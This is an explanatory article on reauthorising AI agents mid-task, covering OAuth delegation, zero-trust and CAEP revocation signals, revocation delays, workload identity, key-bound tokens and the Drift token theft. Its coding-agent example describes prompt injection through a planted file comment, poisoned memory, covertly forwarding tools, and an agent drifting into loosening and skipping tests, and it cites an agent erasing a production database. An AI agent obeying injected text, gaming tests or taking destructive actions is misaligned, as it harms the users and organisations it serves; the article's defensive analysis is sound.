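# Continuous reauthorisation for AI agents whose behaviour may change mid-task

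## What can change while an authorised agent works?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running programs, sending messages or calling other companies' services. This software is called the harness, and it includes the agent's instructions, planning loop, memory, tools and connections to other agents. An agent is only useful if it can access things that belong to somebody, so a person or organisation gives it a grant, which is a limited set of permissions for a task. The agent usually receives the grant once, at the start, when a server issues it a digital credential, and it may then work for hours.

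Continuous reauthorisation means deciding again, during the task, whether the grant still holds and how much of it should be active. Security engineers already do something similar for people and their devices. Zero-trust systems check each access request against current evidence instead of relying on an earlier login, and behavioural biometrics recognise a person by habits such as typing rhythm or mouse movement. Both address the risk that someone else takes over, for example by sitting down at an unlocked laptop, and it is not obvious that AI agents go wrong in the same way. The agent the user approved can still be about to do something the user never approved, and an agent can become, strictly speaking, a different agent without becoming more dangerous. Whether it is the same agent and whether it should keep the same permissions are therefore separate questions.

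### How an agent gets its authority

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, describes two parts to authentication when an agent acts for a user. The agent software has to prove that it is the legitimate client, and the user has to log in and show an intention to delegate. These steps establish who is involved, but not whether the agent may take a particular action for that user at that moment.

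Most of the methods for authorising agents come from OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes an OAuth token as an expression of consent, scope and duration. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, sets out how the process should work for agents. The agent redirects the user's browser to an authorisation server, which issues tokens. The user logs in there, reads what access the agent is requesting and approves it. The server returns a temporary code to the agent. The agent then authenticates itself to the server with its own credentials, never the user's, and exchanges the code for an access token. It attaches the token to its requests,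 and the service receiving them, such as a code host or calendar, checks the token against its own rules before responding.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the IETF standard on trading one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent's token names only the user, so the service cannot tell the agent from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both, which engineers call the "on behalf of" pattern. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) give a sample token in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*. Its subject field holds "user-456", its actor field holds "actor-finance-v1", and another field identifies the application that requested it. Its scope covers reading email and writing to a calendar, and it expires an hour after it is issued. If an agent passes work to another agent, the actor fields can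 nest, leaving a trail back to the user, but Jones and colleagues tell services to treat the earlier actors as information only and to base access decisions on the current one.

Practice lags behind this. The sample token comes from a draft that lapsed in February 2026, and McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards still lack a consistent way to represent the acting party across different kinds of token. The IETF's working group on software identity has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as a starting point. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that any number of programs can present. A shared key doesn't identify any one agent, so it can't be used to check whether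 the same agent is still at work. Long tasks cause trouble even when a token names both parties.

### Why one decision suits a long task badly

An OAuth server decides what an agent may do when it issues the token. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that permits reading documents and sending email. Each action is fine alone, but an agent could do one after the other to send a confidential file to an outside address. The token doesn't rule this out, because the server issued it before there was any sequence of actions to assess.

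This is tolerable for an ordinary program, because somebody wrote its steps in advance. An agent's steps come from a loop. Kasselman and colleagues describe the agent passing its available context (the request, standing instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results) to the model, whose output selects a tool. The agent then invokes the tool and adds the result to the context for the next round. By the fortieth round, much of that context may not have existed when the user clicked "approve". In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) add that the plan is often incomplete when the user delegates the task, and that the agent may discover which file or service it needs only after looking at intermediate results. To avoid blocking useful work, the user therefore has to grant broad access, which means approving actions nobody has thought of yet.

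A token can also remain valid after the permission behind it is used up. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who allows an agent to buy one item. The agent hands the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Neither exceeds its limit, but the user ends up with two items. The same can happen after a timeout if the original order went through and the agent tries again.

Token expiry offers only limited protection when an agent changes mid-task. A four-hour task on one-hour tokens needs three renewals, and South warns that developers have to arrange these without loosening the agent's permissions. An ordinary renewal confirms that the same registered client is asking, but does not check what the agent has read or stored since the last one. Kasselman and colleagues want the renewal of an agent's own credentials to serve as a checkpoint, with fresh evidence about its software and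 surroundings. Services can also send each other revocation signals mid-session. But a person or system still has to notice a reason to refuse or revoke, and some reasons are much easier to notice than others.

### One coding agent, six changes

Suppose a developer has authorised a coding agent to repair a failing test. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses nearly the same example. The harness runs on a company machine and sends its prompts to a model hosted by an outside provider. The developer expects the agent to read the code, edit it and run the tests, but the agent's token grants broader permission to write to the repository, including the release branch. In this company, writing to that branch releases the code to customers. Permissions can easily lose detail in this way. Zhou and Zhang describe a case in which permission to send one summary to one person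 becomes general permission to send mail when the server issues the credential.

Six things might then happen.

| Change | Who is acting? | How does the agent behave? | What would the next action do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another program steals and uses the token | A different program | The real agent carries on as before | Whatever the thief chooses, within the token's scope |
| The provider substitutes the model | Same harness, different model | Perhaps differently, perhaps only slightly | Draws on the same tools and permissions |
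| A file hijacks the agent | Same agent | Differently, and suddenly | Serves the attacker, with the same tools |
| Memory or tools change | Same model, altered harness | Often differently | Possibly more than before |
| Work moves from testing to deployment | Same agent | As before | Reaches customers |
| Behaviour drifts | Same agent, longer history | Differently, by degrees | Depends on how far it has drifted |

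Theft and model substitution change who is acting, and altering the agent's memory or tools partly does. Hijacking and drift change how the agent behaves. The move to deployment changes only what the next action would do.

The simplest change is that someone steals the agent's access token. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, and Jones and colleagues explain that a client can present one without further proof that it is entitled to it. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a token in a log file or crash dump, copies it, and uses it for a new transaction with different details. In the coding case, the thief's program writes to the repository with a token that still carries the developer's and agent's names. The code host's records attribute the changes to the agent, while the real agent may still be rerunning the test. This case most resembles the stranger at the unlocked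 laptop. Binding the token to a cryptographic key solves much of the problem, because a copied token is useless without the key, but a thief who also obtains the key can still use the token.

Model substitution is harder to detect because the credential never belonged to the model. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model have no access to the agent's credentials, so that an attacker cannot use injected text to extract them. That seems right, but it means that a successful login is evidence only about the harness. If the provider starts answering the same requests with a cheaper model, or an updated one under the old name, the harness keeps running and the token stays valid. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish several layers of identity that people often conflate: the trained model, the configured agent with its prompt and tools, the running process (or workload), and the delegated authority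 that a token carries. Strong evidence at one layer does not transfer to another. In their account, a workload certificate authenticates the container but not its contents. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model, provide no cryptographic guarantee that the model on the server is the one described.

Zhang and Zhang define the authorised party as the model plus its harness, because looking at the model alone would miss changes in the parts that select and carry out its actions. By that definition, a new model in an old harness is a different authorised party, though the change may not affect its permissions. They note that a model upgrade can leave the effects the agent can produce unchanged. Whether the grant still holds then depends on whether its terms limited it to a particular provider or class of trust.

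Hijacking is the reverse case, because the agent's behaviour changes while everything a login could check stays the same. Suppose the agent opens a data file used by the test, and an outsider has planted a comment in it telling the agent to upload the configuration file to a particular address before running the tests. If the agent complies, it still has the same model, harness code, process and token, so every check on those will correctly pass. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source with the authority to approve one. A file in the repository can supply facts about what the function should return, but it cannot give permission to send anything anywhere. This distinction is hard to enforce because facts and permissions both arrive as text in the same context.

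An agent's memory and tools can change during a task. Zhang and Zhang imagine the coding agent storing untrusted tool output as a reusable rule, or replacing a local test routine with one that works over the network. The stored rule can keep shaping the agent's actions long after the file it came from has left the agent's context, so a brief hijacking becomes a lasting one. With the networked routine, running the tests now sends data off the machine. A tool can also change remotely. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that begins forwarding data to an external service while its name and accepted arguments stay the same, so a check on the agent's list of tools would not detect the change.

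An agent that keeps notes changes its own memory every few minutes in normal work, so it would fail a strict test of sameness almost at once, for no good reason. Zhang and Zhang base their test on whether the changed part can influence an action that the grant covers, and they give formal rules for when a grant remains valid. This standard is sensible but hard to apply, because somebody has to judge which notes are harmless.

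The task can also enter a new phase while the agent stays the same. Suppose a coding agent's fix passes its test, and the next step is to push it to the release branch. The model, harness and tool list haven't changed, and the agent is behaving as a competent coding agent would. But edits on a scratch branch affect nobody, while this push reaches customers and may be hard to reverse. Zhang and Zhang call a change of phase the clearest case that monitoring capabilities alone will miss. The check has to examine the action, because recognising the agent won't reveal the change.

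An agent's behaviour can drift gradually, without an attack. For example, an agent might spend its first hour looking for the bug behind a failing test. Three hours and many failed attempts later, it has started loosening the test's conditions, then skipping related tests, and each step looks like a small extension of the one before. Zhang and Zhang cite findings that safety can decline as an agent accumulates memory in ordinary use, and that even benign experience can have this effect in high-risk settings. Their own paper is formal and does not measure how common such changes are in deployed agents. Monitoring for drift also requires a stable baseline. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so some variation in an agent's behaviour is not evidence of drift.

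### Counting the mistakes

Recognising an agent or a person by behaviour is a matter of degree. It begins with enrolment, the collection of reference samples, such as a few dozen sessions of the real coding agent or ten minutes of a person's typing. The system scores new behaviour by how closely it resembles these samples, and an operator sets the threshold above which it accepts. False acceptance means accepting the wrong subject, and false rejection means rejecting the right one. The biometrics industry also uses the terms false match rate and false non-match rate, which "trade off with the decision threshold", according to ID Tech Wire's *FMR and FNMR*.

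These invented scores show how the threshold affects false rejection and false acceptance. Ten sessions of the real agent score 45, 58, 64, 71, 76, 80, 84, 88, 91 and 95. Ten sessions of other agents score 12, 20, 27, 33, 38, 44, 49, 55, 62 and 73. With the threshold at 50, the system refuses one real session (the 45) and accepts three impostors (55, 62 and 73), so false rejection is 10% and false acceptance is 30%. At 60, both rates are 20%. At 75, the system accepts no impostors but refuses four of the ten real sessions.

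The rate at which the two errors are equally frequent, here 20%, is the equal error rate. It is popular because it reduces a system to one number that doesn't depend on anybody's choice of threshold. Nobody has to run a system at that point, though. A company guarding its release branch might put up with 40% false rejections to get the zero, and for a scratch branch it surely would not. (Zero out of ten is thin evidence in any case. A system that really accepted a quarter of impostors would produce it about one time in eighteen.)

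The impostors in the test must also resemble those that occur in practice. If a recogniser has samples from four models and must always pick one of them, it will label a fifth model swapped in by the provider as whichever of the four is most similar, which may well be the approved one. An open-set test includes subjects absent from the reference samples, which the system should report as unknown. This is the test to look for in cases of model substitution, because the customer cannot choose what the provider substitutes.

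All these measures depend on agreement about who the right subject is. That's easy with a stolen token. But a recogniser that accepts a hijacked agent has made no error, since this is still the enrolled agent, so the false acceptance rate can be zero while the configuration file goes to the attacker. If the agent has rewritten half its memory since enrolment, whether a refusal is a false rejection or a correct one depends on what the developer meant by "the same agent" when approving it.

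## What do zero-trust systems check again during a session?

Zero-trust systems check whether an account is still active, whether a laptop has its security updates and whether a request comes from an expected network. Most of this information comes from existing records, so checking it involves less guesswork than scoring behaviour, such as how someone types. Its usefulness for AI agents depends on whether any of these records would change when an agent's behaviour does, and how soon the service the agent is using would receive the update.

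### Who decides, and on what evidence

The usual reference is *Zero Trust Architecture*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2020 as Special Publication 800-207. It separates access decisions from their enforcement. A policy decision point contains a policy engine, which decides whether to allow access, and a policy administrator, which carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection and issuing any session token. A policy enforcement point between the requester and the resource allows or blocks requests, and can end a connection that has already begun. If the coding agent's company put a gateway in front of its code host, that would be the enforcement point.

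The policy engine uses several kinds of evidence. Identity records give the account, its role and how its owner logged in. Device management software reports the state of the machine, including missing updates and known weaknesses. Activity logs and threat reports indicate possible risks. Each resource also has its own rules, which may be stricter for a release branch than for a scratch branch. The engine can require every condition in a fixed list, or combine the evidence into a score and compare it with a threshold. It can also compare a request with recent history to detect unusual activity, such as a clerk suddenly opening far more personnel files than usual.

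Under NIST's model, a zero-trust system grants access session by session, and each organisation sets its own policy on when users must log in again, for example after a certain time, when they request a new resource or when their activity is unusual. Between logins, the system rechecks the conditions of access but assumes that the user is the same person. *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) describes the aim as enforcement "without constant reauthentication". A stranger using an unlocked laptop has the right account, device and network, and will pass most of these checks until the pattern of requests looks odd. Zero trust is therefore better suited to deciding whether access should continue than to establishing who is using the account.

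Many token systems do not even recheck the conditions. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on the blog of the security firm ERNW, describes how this works in Entra, Microsoft's login service for business customers. The service that receives an access token usually checks its signature, expiry time and permissions without contacting Entra. Even after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens (the longer-lived credentials that a program exchanges for new access tokens), an attacker can keep using a stolen access token for up to 90 minutes.

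Microsoft addresses this problem by having Entra notify services when something relevant happens. It rejected having services check the token with the issuer at every request, which it considers to take too many resources at its scale. It also tried making tokens expire sooner, but found that shorter lifetimes "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks".

### A revocation, step by step

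Until recently, companies had no common standard for such notices. The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced the final versions of three specifications on 16 September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework governs how one system sends security events to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what session information those events can contain. The third, Risk Information Sharing and Coordination, covers changes to an account's security. Apple, IBM and Okta had already adopted the specifications, as had Google, according to Tulshibagwale.

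Suppose the coding agent's company finds malicious software on the machine where the harness runs, and an administrator revokes the session. The code host will be notified only if it has already set up a stream of events with the identity provider, the service that handles the company's logins. Depending on how the stream is configured, the identity provider (the transmitter) pushes events as they occur, or the code host (the receiver) polls for them. The receiver can also request a test event to confirm that the stream works.

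When the administrator acts, the identity provider creates a security event token, which is a short signed message. In the samples in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), the message lists its issuer, intended receiver, unique number, time of issue and subject, which can be a user, a device, a single session or a combination. It also includes the event, here "session revoked". The identity provider can add when the event happened, who or what triggered it, and a reason in words, with one version for administrators and another for the user. The code host fetches the identity provider's public key and checks the signature, since otherwise anyone could log people out with forged messages.

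CAEP lets the receiver decide how to respond. The code host might end the session, make it read-only or require a new login. Microsoft documents one full sequence for its own version, continuous access evaluation (CAE). When the client program next presents its token, the service checks that the token is valid and then checks for any revocation event concerning the user. If there is one, the service refuses the request with an error containing a "claim challenge", a notice that the client needs a new token even though the old one hasn't expired. The client then sends its refresh token to Entra, which evaluates all the conditions again and prompts the user to log in.

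That last step suits a person at a keyboard. An agent working overnight must stop and wait for the developer, which is safe but may delay the task until morning. An agent that holds the developer's password might instead answer the prompt itself, which is worse because the new login would then show only that the agent still has the password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes people handing their own credentials to agents as a common pattern.

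### Eight events and six changes

Cappalli and Tulshibagwale define eight types of event.

| CAEP event | What it reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Session revoked | Someone or something has ended a session | Access attempts from several regions |
| Token claims change | A statement inside a token has a new value | The user's role changes |
| Credential change | A credential is new, altered, revoked or deleted | The user registers a security key |
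| Assurance level change | The login method is now stronger or weaker | A one-time code follows a password |
| Device compliance change | A device starts or stops meeting the rules | A laptop leaves a trusted location |
| Session established | A new session has begun | A service confirms a login |
| Session presented | A service has seen the session in use | A provider lists a user's live sessions |
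| Risk level change | A subject's risk is now low, medium or high | A password turns up in a data breach |

Of the six changes in the coding example, a stolen token fits this list best. A "session presented" event can include a fingerprint of the client software, so an identity provider that receives these reports might notice two programs using the same session. The fingerprint describes some qualities of the session but doesn't identify it. An earlier draft by Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2024) also let services report the user's network addresses, which would have helped here, but the final version drops them. Once somebody suspects theft, a "session revoked" event can stop the thief, but it also stops the real agent if both use the same session.

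The standard defines no event for model substitution. The nearest is "token claims change", which can carry a new value for any statement in a token. In principle it could report a new model if the token had named the old one, but someone would also have to tell the identity provider about the switch. The model's host knows about it, but the standard does not require the host to take part in the exchange, and a host that has switched to a cheaper model without disclosing it has a reason not to.

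Hijacking an agent changes no account, credential or device, so there is nothing to report unless a separate detector notices the hijacking. The detector could then send a "risk level change" event, which must include the risk level and whose risk it is. The sender can add a reason as free text, such as "suspected prompt injection". But the standard has no shared list of reasons, so another company's code host could rely only on the level, such as "high".

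Changes to memory and tools would mostly go unreported too. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale mention unapproved software as a possible cause of higher device risk, so a new test routine installed on the company's machine might trigger an event. A new rule in the agent's notes or a remote tool that starts forwarding data elsewhere probably wouldn't. Gradual drift could in principle raise the risk level from low to medium to high, if someone had a way to measure the drift.

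There is no event for the move from testing to deployment either, but one may not be needed. A request to push to the release branch names that branch, so a policy enforcement point can recognise it and the policy engine can require fresh approval for that action alone. Here the older part of zero trust, the decision on each request, helps more with agents than the newer exchange of signals. It works only if the request shows what is at stake, which "write to the release branch" does but "run this script" might not.

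None of the eight CAEP events refers specifically to a model, a prompt, a tool or a task phase. Two companies could agree privately to include such information in "token claims change" or "risk level change", and any detector's finding can lead to a "session revoked" event. CAEP is useful for acting on a finding after somebody has made it, but it was clearly written for other kinds of findings, although its abstract mentions "robotic users". The 2024 draft lists four possible initiators of an event (an administrator, a user, a policy or a system), and it is unclear which describes an agent that has rewritten its own instructions.

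*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft companion specification to CAEP, sets out the minimum that products must support to work together. It covers three events: session revoked, credential change and device compliance change. A product has to support only one of them. The profile omits the two flexible events that could carry information about an agent, so services can't count on a product that meets the profile to support them.

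The profile's rules for naming subjects may cause more trouble. For ordinary events, products must support email addresses and account identifiers from a named issuer, but they need not support references to a particular session. These identifiers can single out an agent that has its own account, but not one working under the developer's account, and revoking that agent's access could log the developer out of everything. South adds that an agent may alternate between acting on its own and acting for a user, so the right subject could change during a task.

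The profile is also unfinished. According to OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), a 60-day public review began on 27 July 2026, with a vote to follow in late September. After feedback called for a number of changes, the working group agreed on 15 September to revise the draft and start again with a 15-day group review and another 60-day public review. Those reviews and a 14-day vote take 89 days, so the profile could not become final before mid-December even if the group had restarted at once.

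### How much can an agent do before revocation arrives?

Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) is the best-documented large deployment. An ordinary access token lasts an hour by default. A client that supports CAE can receive one that lasts up to 28 hours, because security events should end access early if something goes wrong. Microsoft aims to respond in near real time but warns that an event may take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Rules about network addresses take effect instantly, because the service being accessed keeps a copy of them and checks each request against it.

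ERNW's researchers measured the delays by triggering each type of event three times for each of four services and sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused one. SharePoint and Teams mostly cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. Microsoft Graph, through which programs reach many Microsoft services, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Cutting off access because of high user risk often took two to five minutes, because Entra first has to compute the risk. Three runs per case is a small sample, as the researchers say, but the results are consistent with Microsoft's warning that delays can reach 15 minutes.

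The damage an agent can do during such a delay depends on how fast it works. Okta, which sells identity services, gives round figures of 5,000 operations a minute for AI agents and 50 for a typical app. An agent that calls its model before each action will be far slower, though it could reach such speeds by writing and running a script. For the slower case, the table assumes one action every ten seconds.

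| Time until access ends | Where the figure comes from | Actions at 6 a minute | Actions at 5,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | SharePoint and Teams, fast case | 1 | 833 |
| 40 seconds | SharePoint and Teams, slow case | 4 | 3,333 |
| 5 minutes | Exchange, slow case | 30 | 25,000 |
| 15 minutes | Microsoft's stated maximum for events | 90 | 75,000 |
| 1 hour | Default token expires, no event | 360 | 300,000 |
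| 28 hours | Longest CAE token expires, no event | 10,080 | 8,400,000 |

These times are counted from when somebody triggers the event, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem. Even the small numbers in the first row matter, because a single action can do serious damage. Okta cites an agent at the software company Replit that erased 1,206 executive records from a live database within seconds in July 2025. A push to the release branch is also a single action. No plausible improvement in revocation speed would help in such cases, so the only useful check is one made before the action.

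For most of the six changes, no event would occur, so the last row or the one above it applies. The 28-hour token is therefore a poor choice for agents. Microsoft says the longer lifetime does not affect security, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) accepts that reasoning only on conditions, under the heading that extended lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". Microsoft lists five critical events, all concerning a user: someone deletes or disables the account, changes the password, turns on multifactor authentication or revokes the refresh tokens, or Entra detects high user risk. A hijacked agent working for a blameless developer triggers none of these, and it would keep its token for longer than under the older system. ERNW found the extended lifetime at only seven services, and administrators can return it to 60–90 minutes by setting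 how often users must sign in.

CAE also covers few services. The researchers obtained readable tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services and found support for CAE in 33 of them, or about 4.5%. Azure DevOps, which hosts code, is one of the 33. This helps in the coding example, because Microsoft acknowledges that without CAE, Azure DevOps may take up to an hour to respond to a deleted account. Azure Key Vault, where companies keep passwords and encryption keys, showed no sign of support. Other companies' services cannot adopt CAE because Microsoft offers no public way to do so, although Microsoft can protect the route to those services for customers who buy its network security product.

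Even when a service supports CAE, the client chooses each time whether to request a revocable token. The harness therefore has to request one and handle any challenge that follows. A thief with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary token instead, unless the company has bound the refresh token to a device.

Narrowing a user's permissions is slower than ending their session. Microsoft warns that changes to access policies or group membership may take up to a day to apply, or up to two hours in the cases it has optimised. ERNW's researchers note that removing a role is not among the documented events. If the company wanted its agent to keep testing but lose access to the release branch, and controlled that access through a group, the fastest documented option would be to revoke the user's whole session. Reauthorising an agent will often mean reducing its permissions partway through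 a task, which is what the system for human users handles least well.

### What identity providers offer for agents

Companies that sell identity services have begun to treat agents as account holders. In *Agentic AI identity management*, IBM offers to register every agent under a unique, verifiable identity instead of using shared keys, and to tie its actions to a user's intent. Okta calls for access systems that evaluate context continuously and track delegation from one organisation to another. NIST describes many vendors building agent registries and tools for issuing agents' credentials, delegating rights and managing policy. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that the chipmaker's platform combines controls on a running agent with optional hardware-based monitoring.

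A separate identity solves a real problem. It lets an administrator disable one agent without locking out the developer, and it gives a CAEP message something to point to. But it brings the agent only to where a human employee stands on the first day, with an account, some permissions and a manager. What keeps an employee's access current afterwards is the flow of events about passwords, devices and login methods, and an agent has few good equivalents. It has no second factor to present when challenged. Registering an agent doesn't generate an event when its model or tools change, unless somebody also builds a check for that. (The next section takes up the evidence that software can give about itself.)

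Revocation may also be less dependable for software accounts than for people. *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation*, on michev.info, describes a test of CAE on a service principal, Microsoft's term for an account that belongs to a program. The result contradicted Microsoft's documentation, and the tester first guessed that enforcement depended on a premium licence that the documentation didn't mention. One undated test establishes little about the service today, but a company that plans to rely on revoking its agents' access should still test revocation before it needs it.

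In its response to a NIST inquiry, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that users and agents expect fine-grained answers from access systems that are still maturing. The Technology Policy Institute's digest of responses to the same inquiry, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those who favour unique credentials for agents, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. It also reports agreement that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a foundation but are incomplete for agents.

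### NIST's agent identity project

NIST is working on the gap through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invited comments until 2 April. They ask how zero-trust principles can apply to an agent's permissions, and whether policies can update when its context changes, for example when it gains access to new tools. They also ask whether the description of an agent's identity should be fixed or vary with the task, and how to limit permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. These questions are close to those raised by the six changes, and NIST did not propose answers to them in February.

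The proposed project has a narrower scope. It would cover agents inside an organisation, including those that write and deploy software, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Booth and colleagues are considering standards including OAuth, as well as a framework for identifying running software and an access-control standard that can update its policies in response to events. They also plan to apply SP 800-207. Shared Signals and CAEP are not on the list, which is surprising given the question about changing context, though the list was open to suggestions.

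Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments on a new online hub and a switch from a fixed comment period to rolling feedback. The centre now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".

NIST's August post draws on the same comments and focuses on old mistakes. It warns against shared credentials, keys that never expire, overly broad permissions and agents that run under a user's own account. It also warns against asking a person to approve too much, because people who face constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading. This limits how often any system can turn to the user when a check fails. The post mostly recommends existing standards, such as short-lived tokens limited to one service and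 bound to a key. Several readers objected under the post that these remedies don't address what the agent does after the initial check.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. They cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). A second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October, and Galluzzo was due to present the planned demonstration project at a conference on 10 November. Standards bodies are also still working on agent identity. It was a recurring theme at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), and came up in the groups responsible for OAuth and for software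 identity, as well as in an exploratory session on tracing what agents do with delegated authority.

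## Can software prove it is still the approved agent?

Giving an agent its own account doesn't stop another program from using that account's credentials. To show that it is the one making a request, the approved program has to present evidence that an impostor can't easily copy. Engineers use three main kinds. A workload identity is a certificate that a program receives after a local check of its running process. A key-bound token works only for a client that can also sign with a particular private key. Hardware attestation is a statement about the loaded code, signed by the processor.

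### An identity for a running process

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is an open standard for identifying running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. The standard addresses an old problem that *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) calls "credential zero": a program that keeps its passwords in a secure store needs a first password to open the store. SPIRE avoids this by identifying the program from facts that the machine it runs on already has.

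SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a program gets an identity. An administrator registers the program with a central server and lists the properties a process must have to receive that identity. Each machine runs a small helper, which SPIRE calls an agent, though it is unrelated to AI. The helper first proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document from the cloud provider or a private key held in a security chip. When the coding agent's harness starts and requests an identity, the helper checks with the operating system which user account the process runs under and where its file is on disk. It may also check with the system that manages the company's containers, the sealed packages in which many programs run. If the results match the registered properties, the harness receives a certificate signed by the central server.

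The value of the certificate depends on what the administrator listed. Vega's example lists four requirements for a payments service: the security group of its machine, the part of the container system it runs in, its service account and the ID of its container image. The image ID is the most useful of these for an agent, because a rebuilt harness would have a different one. If the administrator listed only the user account and the file path, any program later installed at that path would get the same identity.

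These certificates last an hour by default, and the helper replaces each one, with its key, before it expires. Vega describes this as resting on "continuous assessment" of the program and its surroundings. Although that sounds close to continuous reauthorisation, the properties assessed, such as the service account and the image, stay the same unless somebody moves or replaces the program. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the program until the key expires. A break-in at the central server's database is worse, because the attacker could register their own programs.

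Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and policy documents for use with agents and rated only this family of workload identity standards as ready for production. They add that one agent configuration may run as thousands of processes at once, and that workload identity can tell them apart. An administrator could then cut off one misbehaving copy without stopping the rest. The standard leaves permissions to other systems, and Vega lists authorisation among its non-goals. In the coding example, the certificate covers only the harness, because the model runs on another company's machines, which the helper can't inspect.

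### Tying a token to a key

A service that accepts bearer tokens will accept them from anyone. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines an alternative called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The client creates a pair of keys and, when it requests a token, proves that it holds the private key. The authorisation server ties the token to the matching public key. With every request, the client then sends a new signed message containing the type of request, the address it is going to, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. A hash is a short string computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly produces a different hash. The service checks the signature, confirms that the key is the one tied to the token, and refuses the request if anything doesn't match.

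This evidence is therefore new at every request, while a workload certificate may be an hour old. But the client signs its own evidence, so no outside party vouches for what the client is. Fett and colleagues state that the mechanism doesn't authenticate the client and that a valid proof is not enough to decide access. The signature also excludes the request body, by design, to keep the mechanism simple, so two uploads to the same address can carry different code and both have valid proofs.

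A client can also sign messages in advance. Fett and colleagues imagine a bank employee who generates future-dated proofs on a work computer and copies them to another machine to get around the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service supplied.

Malicious code running inside the client is harder to defend against. If the private key sits in a hardware module that won't release it, an intruder can't steal the key but can still use it to sign requests while the client is online. Fett and colleagues, writing about malicious scripts in web pages, see no feasible defence at this level except keeping untrusted code out. A hijacked agent poses much the same problem, but its attacker doesn't need to run code, because the harness will sign whatever request the model's output calls for.

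### The Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy records from many companies. Drift, made by the sales software company Salesloft, answers visitors on its customers' websites. Its tokens gave access to those customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google's threat researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

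According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on the code host GitHub between March and June. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacks on Salesforce customers began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and access keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

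Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of an attack on its own account. The attacker first logged in on 12 August, then spent several days counting records and learning how much data a client could request. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later and found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. Delivering revocation notices faster would not have helped during the first week, because nobody had yet noticed anything to revoke.

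Key-bound tokens would have stopped the attack in the form it took, because the attackers sent their requests from rented servers and through the anonymising network Tor, where a stolen token would have been useless without its key. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) makes this argument for DPoP and for mutual TLS, an older method in which client and server each prove they hold a key when they connect. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that attackers also tried a stolen Drift token against Okta's own Salesforce account. They failed, it says, mainly because Okta had taken the much simpler step of restricting the network addresses from which Salesforce would accept requests.

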